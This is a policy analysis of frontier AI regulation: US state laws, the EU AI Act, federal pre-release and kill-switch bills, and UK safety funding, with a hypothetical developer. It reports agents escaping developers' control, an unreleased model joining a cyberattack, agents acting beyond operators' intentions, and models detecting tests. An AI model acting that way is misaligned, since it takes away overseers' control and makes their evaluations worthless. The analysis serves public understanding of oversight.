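| Required tests | Those in the developer's own framework | Those in the developer's own framework | Those in the developer's own framework | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing |
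| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No yearly audit; the code often calls for outside evaluators |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission |
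| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What would a breach cost?

If Northfield broke the AI Act, the Commission could fine it up to 3 percent of its $20 billion annual turnover. That is $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. A single violation in California would cost the company at most $1 million, or 26 minutes of revenue.

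Matching the EU's ceiling would take 600 maximum penalties in California or 201 in New York. The state laws are unclear about how to count a breach that continues for weeks, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so a prosecutor might count one failure as many violations. But even 80 separate failures to report an incident would bring penalties of at most $80 million in California and $238 million in New York.

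These caps are too low to deter a large company by themselves. If ignoring a promised test let Northfield release its model a month earlier and earn an extra $100 million, the California penalty would take back 1 percent of the gain. Bad publicity and other lawsuits may deter it more. The penalties in the California and New York laws also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

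The EU's $600 million is the maximum fine. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and keep the fine proportionate, so the actual amount could be lower. It can also fine a company that withholds documents or refuses access to a model, which helps it get evidence before it has proved any other breach.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under its enforcement decree, safety duties apply to the most advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That fine is negligible for a company the size of Northfield, so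 the ministry's power to order corrections matters more.

China regulates services offered to the public rather than the amount of computation. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. The American states have no such check before release, but China's is largely a check on content. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks, many of them about political speech, discrimination and privacy. The measures don't cover research models that the public can't use, so an incident like the Hugging Face attack could begin with an exempt model. A 2025 government framework discusses loss of control, but it isn't binding.

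### What enforcement has looked like so far

The clearest test of Californian law came on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than on SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies.

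OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In its complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. OpenAI replied that it is cooperating and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

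The unfair competition law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But a court might count one violation for every customer misled, as the California Supreme Court did under a related statute in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973). The maximum penalty for misleading 240,000 customers would then be $600 million. OpenAI may therefore face a larger penalty under this older, general law than under the one California wrote for frontier models.

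The public doesn't yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly reports starting in January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the most detailed study of the law so far, therefore deals mainly with choices California still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It concludes that the state needs better evaluators, more information about serious incidents and a way to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. One contributor to the study has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates.

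On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. By early December, it did not appear to have announced any fines. This is weak evidence of how strict it will be, because an investigation takes longer than four months and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's proposals for stronger rules

Newsom released recommendations for tougher law on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued. A state agency had prepared them with four outside experts after the summer's cyberattacks. The main change is that the state would set baseline safety standards, instead of each company setting its own, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

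CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the other proposals, which address several of the gaps in SB 53. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that use.

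The state would license auditors and might assign them to developers. An auditor that relies on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assigning auditors would weaken that pressure, although developers would still pay the auditors' fees.

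Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would have to be the least restrictive one that removed the threat, and that a developer could challenge it in court. The proposal is not binding until the legislature, which returns on 7 December, passes it.

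### Are the laws too heavy or too light?

Meta, Alphabet, OpenAI and the trade group TechNet lobbied against SB 53 because they wanted uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz saw some merit in the law but feared it would encourage other states to regulate. If each state chose its own tests and deadlines, a developer could spend more effort on paperwork than on safety, and the smallest companies would find it hardest to keep up.

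So far the states have mostly copied one another. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they are largely consistent. Northfield could use one framework in all three states and apply the shortest deadline everywhere. California and New York also let their regulators accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Illinois's law had broad support from both parties and passed the state's House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

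The objection could become stronger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that Michigan and Massachusetts have bills of their own. California's new proposals would take its requirements well beyond those of the other two states. Some members of Congress want a federal law to override state rules on how developers build models.

The existing rules look like a small burden for a company like Northfield. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any state required it. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because a legal duty stops competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. Illinois's audits will cost more, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* reports that some industry groups still oppose them. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the total cost. If the laws cost $100 million a year and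 removed 1 percent of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, they would break even if that catastrophe had a 1 percent chance of happening each year.

Critics on the other side doubt that the laws remove even that much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can penalise them for breaking their own promises but not for promising too little.

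Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 more favourably, as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones that the public can check and the state can enforce. A developer that drops a safety commitment must now publish and justify the change, which it could previously have made without telling anyone. Customers, journalists and rival companies can also compare its framework with others. This is an improvement, but it depends on outsiders knowing whether the company follows its framework, which makes Illinois's audits important.

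The state laws do well on two criteria for a proportionate response, cost and reversibility. It is hard to think of a milder binding measure, and legislators can amend a reporting duty without much lasting damage. The laws' direct effect on the risk is probably small, so they are useful mainly for the evidence they produce. Their most serious fault as a source of evidence is the definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 leaves out most near misses, which teach a regulator the most because they are common enough to reveal a pattern before anyone dies. Requiring developers to report more of them would add little expense, since developers already have to investigate such events, and it would help legislators write the next round of laws more than a larger fine would.

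## Should governments be able to stop a model before it is released?

US federal law does not require developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Officials can examine some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills to change this. The bills differ mainly in whether a developer would have to wait for approval or could release a model unless the government stopped it.

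### Voluntary review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government early access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that week that the White House was sceptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies.

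The White House Accord followed in September, after the summer's break-ins. According to the Associated Press, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

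Because the accord is voluntary, the deadline depends on political pressure, which may be considerable. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that the review is less optional in practice than on paper. But a later president could drop the arrangement without a vote in Congress. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. They asked for mandatory independent audits and government safety standards.

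### Earlier attempts to require approval

Proposals to check models before release predate the incidents of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS. A year later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess a model's risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to an outside audit, before releasing it. The bill would also have banned the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025).

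Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. His November 2026 proposals revive the idea of outside testing before deployment.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would have kept an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria under a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

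### Licences and emergency orders

If a government requires a licence, the developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it, so the model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. With an emergency order, the developer can release a model whenever it likes unless an official finds a danger and tells it to stop. The choice between the two matters most when the evidence is unclear.

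Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new model from Northfield, the imaginary company with annual revenue of $20 billion, by having it attack a simulated power company. The model takes over the network in three of ten attempts, the same success rate as Claude Mythos Preview had on AISI's simulated company network. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Suppose also that, under the law, a model is too dangerous if it would succeed more than 10 percent of the time.

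Under a licence, Northfield has to show that the rate is below 10 percent. It can't, so it has to delay the release, and it has a strong reason to pay for more tests. If the model succeeded in only eight of another 200 attempts, the plausible range would narrow to about 3 to 9 percent and the regulator could approve the release. If it succeeded in 60, Northfield would have to add safeguards and try again.

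Under an emergency order, the government has to show that the rate is above 10 percent. It can't do that either, so Northfield releases the model. The company now has little reason to pay for more tests, because a bad result could get its model withdrawn. The government has to find the money and access to run those tests itself.

Requiring a licence will therefore sometimes hold back a safe model, and relying on emergency orders will sometimes let a dangerous one out. Releasing a dangerous model is easier to correct if it runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. The case for a licence is strongest for open-weight models, because the mistake can't be corrected once people have downloaded them.

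The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, combines the two systems. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk reports that developers could generally release a model only if they followed the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The deadline protects developers from a slow regulator, but if the agency were overloaded, models would be released unexamined.

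A government can also license the company instead of each model, as it does with banks. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would do both. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Because the charter would depend on Congress, a political dispute could close a company even if all its models were safe.

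### Five proposals compared

Three of the leading proposals would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The first is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The second is the SAFE AI Act. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead the testing. The third is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of 3 December.

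Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would make companies keep a working way to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October.

| Proposal | Who tests | What allows a block | Who decides | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations licensed by Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Commerce Secretary | The emergency power covers it |
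| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Commerce Secretary | Tests come before internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval | New Commerce regulator | The approval rule applies to release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No tests before release | A serious incident | Department of Homeland Security | Only systems offered to others |
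| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The power covers release or use |

Northfield's borderline result would have different consequences under each proposal. Schiff's bill would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it. Under the SAFE draft, the outcome would depend on the standard the government had set. The July version of FRONTIER would almost certainly let the release proceed, because three successes against an undefended simulation hardly prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge of much the same thing. Lieu's bill would give officials no power to act until something had gone wrong.

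The bills also differ in which companies they cover. FRONTIER would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Every developer of such a model would have to produce transparency and incident reports. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

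Anthropic's draft follows the company's June policy framework, which covers a developer that trains very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which SB 53 can leave out. But the draft is much more restrictive about when a release can be blocked. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only the Commerce Department could go to court.

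Requiring a judge would make it harder for a president to use an emergency power against a company he dislikes. But the draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. This supports Hashim's criticism, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

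The draft lets developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. This stops developers from directly paying for a favorable result, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for its next contract. Government evaluators, which the SAFE draft uses, don't have this problem. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, which matters most for tests involving weapons.

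The power to block a release also needs a penalty large enough to make companies comply. Under Lieu's bill, a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Northfield's revenue is about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep most of that revenue. FRONTIER, as introduced, would allow both criminal and civil penalties for companies that don't comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

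Most measures in the SAFE draft, the strictest of the drafts, would not take effect for 18 months, though its emergency power would apply almost immediately. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, Northfield's duties would begin around the end of 2028, by which time the company might have replaced its model several times. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security only 90 days to write its rules, a deadline that is easier to meet because the rules are simpler.

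### Models that never leave the company

A check before release comes too late if the danger begins in the developer's laboratory, as it did when an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face attack. Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that attack, but the bill would probably not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

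FRONTIER's emergency power extends to development and internal use, as Crowell & Moring notes. But officials can't halt something they don't know about, and OpenAI itself was slow to notice the July attack.

The SAFE draft deals with this better, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies and have them test models before internal use. It would also be more burdensome. A developer may run many experimental versions of a model each month, and work would slow badly if each had to wait for a government test. A sensible rule might reserve the tests for models that show a clear jump in ability or have access to the internet.

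### Limits on the pace of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement could make each generation of models arrive faster than the one before, so evaluators might never catch up. The SAFE draft is the first bill to address this directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

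In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different limit, under which a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he also wants mandatory risk assessments before training and internal use, evaluators with "employee-like access" and government authority to block unsafe models. The essay goes further than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October.

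The waiting period would slow development most when progress is dangerously fast. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. Without a waiting period, the company builds four generations in 225 days, and the fourth takes only 15. With a 90-day wait after each of the first three, the same four generations take 495 days. If each generation instead took a year to build, the wait would add only about a quarter to the interval between models.

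A waiting period is also fairly easy to state in law, but someone would have to decide what counts as using a model to build its successor. If Northfield's engineers could still use the new model for everyday programming, the wait would restrain very little. A weakness of the SAFE draft's limits is that there is no agreed way to measure growth in capabilities. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but a developer that finds a more efficient training method could stay within a limit on them and still advance quickly.

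A milder option is to monitor AI development before setting limits. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would only direct CAISI to track how much AI research AI systems do on their own. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Monitoring would give CAISI the data to set a sensible limit later, but it would not slow development in the meantime.

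Critics such as Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, say that slowing down isn't enough. Amodei replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. This shows that Anthropic could manage a voluntary delay, but it isn't evidence that its rivals would follow.

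### Are these powers worth their cost?

Tests may not be reliable enough to justify blocking a release, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and simulations only roughly predict how models behave in real use. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

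Poor tests weaken both licensing and emergency orders. A model could pass a bad test and gain a licence it doesn't deserve, and officials would rarely have enough evidence to issue an emergency order. Governments therefore have good reason to begin with dangers that evaluators can measure fairly well, such as hacking ability, and to give evaluators access to training records and internal incident logs as well as the finished model. The case for waiting for better tests is weaker, since developers already release models based on existing tests.

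Delaying a release also costs money. Suppose Northfield's new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year and be worth another $2 billion a year to customers. A 60-day review that postponed these gains would cost about $660 million. If the review removed 10 percent of the risk that the model would cause a $1 trillion loss, it would break even if that risk was 0.66 percent to begin with. That is a high risk for a single model, but for a $100 trillion loss the break-even risk would be only 0.0066 percent. The review would cost less if it took place while Northfield was still preparing the launch. An emergency order costs much less because it delays only the models that officials stop.

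If a government delayed a release, those waiting would include security teams that want to use the model to find software flaws before attackers do. The June executive order suggests a partial solution, which is to give trusted partners access after the government but before the public.

Regulation can also protect established companies from newcomers that cannot afford to comply, which gives market leaders a reason to favour licences. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say that tying its duties to research spending leaves smaller companies alone, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That works as long as the danger comes from the biggest spenders, but it would also exempt a small company that learned to build a dangerous model cheaply.

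Trump has made almost the opposite complaint, writing in September that the industry's leaders were calling for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented. Each complaint could be true of a different kind of rule. A modest audit requirement might favour large companies over small ones, and a long halt to releases could ruin even the largest.

The administration argues that heavy restrictions could hinder US competitiveness. A federal block would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing an open-weight model, and many ARTEX attackers already use Chinese models. Supporters answer that people adopt a technology faster if they trust it. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

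Beall's comparison applies better to ordinary safety features than to long delays. A shutdown mechanism or a 30-day review would hardly change who leads the race, and it would still prevent accidents at American companies, which caused the best-documented incidents of 2026. But a strict limit on self-improvement, if it worked, would slow American developers a great deal, and its benefit would depend on whether their rivals also slowed down.

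### Should federal law override state law?

Congress can stop states from making their own rules on a subject, a power lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which states may add to. If federal law required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a ceiling would prevent California from adopting its proposed 48-hour deadline, while a floor would allow it.

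Federal attempts to limit state AI laws began before Congress had a federal standard to offer instead. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

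The White House has also pressured legislators directly. In February 2026 it wrote to a leading Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans and incident reports, even though a fellow Republican had written it. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

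In June, Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed to override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The legal scholar Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the override would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

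The sponsors narrowed the override of state law when they introduced FRONTIER in July. That version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision makes the federal rules in those areas a minimum that states could exceed. Jacobs describes the SAFE draft as a minimum too in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). MONITOR also leaves stronger state laws in place, while Anthropic's draft would override some of them.

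Technology companies want one set of national rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December debate that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would remove most of the differences. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government but objected to a three-year freeze on the states because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

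CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that this figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is very little help in estimating the cost of three similar laws on frontier models.

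One practical difficulty with a federal floor is that someone must decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. A state might require reports within 48 hours but only for deaths, while the federal law allowed 72 hours but also covered near misses. A developer could spend years in court over which law applied. The simplest solution is to compare the laws duty by duty and apply the stricter version of each, although this would preserve some of the variation that companies dislike.

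### What could pass

None of these bills had become law by early December. Lieu wants Congress to pass his before the session ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

Those majorities are too small for Democrats to act alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

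A compromise might give the federal government the power to block models in exchange for limits on state AI laws. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that included both, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The effect on safety would depend on how easily officials could use the power. If they could block a model only after proving that catastrophe was imminent, they might almost never do so, and the states would have given up rules that already apply.

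## What does public spending on AI safety buy?

Britain has no frontier AI law and cannot block the release of a model, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests frontier models, according to Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. Britain also funds safety research, gives outside researchers computing power, and strengthens defences against cyberattacks and disease. This makes it the best place to see what public money can achieve without binding rules.

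### Why companies spend too little

Suppose a method for spotting models that hide their abilities would cost £10 million to develop. It would be worth £4 million to each of five developers and £100 million to everyone else, because attacks would become less likely. The total benefit would be 12 times the cost, but no developer would pay for the method alone. The five could split the bill, but each would do better if the other four paid. Economists call such a method a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others, and it is hard to keep out those who haven't paid.

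Competition makes the problem worse. The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Jones told Gilson (2026) that a company that slows down to work on safety can't stop its rivals from racing ahead, so it races too.

Companies pay for some safety research because customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files. Taxpayers get very little from funding work that a company would have done anyway. Public money therefore adds most when it funds work that a developer has little to gain from, such as independent tests that might embarrass it or protection for people who aren't its customers.

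Countries face the same temptation to let others pay, since British tests also protect people who pay no British tax.

### Britain's October package

On 24 October 2026, four days before its budget, the British government announced about £600 million of AI funding. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists the items, of which the largest for safety and security are:

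- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £130 million for cyber defence
- £120 million more for AISI.

These come to £415 million, about two-thirds of the total. Most of the rest supports industry and research, including £60 million to invest in robotics and manufacturing companies and £18 million for a chip design academy. CNA does not give a period for any of the sums, so they cannot be compared with yearly budgets.

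### Testing bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it receives £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing infrastructure. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million over several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, but that probably includes the yearly £66 million.

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute to study AI safety and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

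This money buys ministers an independent view of the technology. In September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament of AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) also lists AISI among the organisations whose AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions. A public testing body therefore needs secure test environments as much as a company does.

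Developers benefit too. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US testing body, CAISI, had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one working day. AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse.

CAISI has had much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have given it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, Axios reported, slightly more than AISI's £66 million. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own institute in 2024, and Australia announced A$29.9 million for one in 2025. Neither institute could test every major model in depth on that budget, so both have good reason to share the work with Britain and the United States.

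### Research grants

A testing body can find a dangerous behaviour without knowing how to remove it. Governments pay outside researchers to look for solutions, usually through grants. AISI's Challenge Fund, for instance, has £5 million and pays up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund could therefore support 25 projects at the maximum grant.

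AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities, and offers grants of up to £1 million. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI later added $7.5 million.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that funds risky long-term research, has taken a more ambitious approach. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. For a system that balances supply and demand on a power grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and state what must never happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI would then propose a plan together with a proof that the plan obeys those limits. A simple program would check the proof,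 and an ordinary control system would take over if the proof failed.

A proof could give much stronger assurance than a test because it covers every case in the mathematical model, but it would not cover anything the engineers left out of the model. Power grids are also far easier to describe mathematically than an AI agent with internet access.

Safety is a small part of ARIA's work. The agency will receive at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). UKRI, Britain's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over a similar period, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is about £400 million a year, six times AISI's yearly funding, but most of it supports general AI research.

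### Computing power for outside researchers

University researchers can rarely afford to run large experiments on AI models. Britain's AI Research Resource gives them time on public supercomputers, and the 2025 Spending Review funded a twentyfold increase in its capacity. This should produce more research that doesn't depend on AI companies, though safety researchers must share the machines with scientists in fields such as medicine and climate.

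Computing power is less useful without access to the models. A researcher with a thousand chips can inspect the internal workings of an open-weight model, but not those of a closed one unless its developer agrees. Safety research on the most capable systems therefore still depends heavily on the companies that develop them.

Safety spending may also buy more when it comes early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a developer that initially gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research. In one scenario, shifting more computing power from customers to safety, especially early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. Safety knowledge gained early reduces every later danger, so a supercomputer that opens in 2030 may be worth much less than a smaller one available now. The starting risk is an assumption, and the model describes choices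 inside a company with far more computing power than any university.

### Cyber and biological defences

Defences work regardless of who built the AI, which is not guaranteed for the other three uses of public money. Vaccines also work against natural outbreaks, so money spent on them is not wasted if AI turns out to add little biological risk.

The £130 million for cyber defence pays for two projects. According to Eastern Eye, £60 million goes to a National Cyber Shield that uses AI agents to strengthen defences. The other £70 million goes to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. In April the UK government (2026) had already promised £90 million over three years to improve cyber resilience, including at small businesses.

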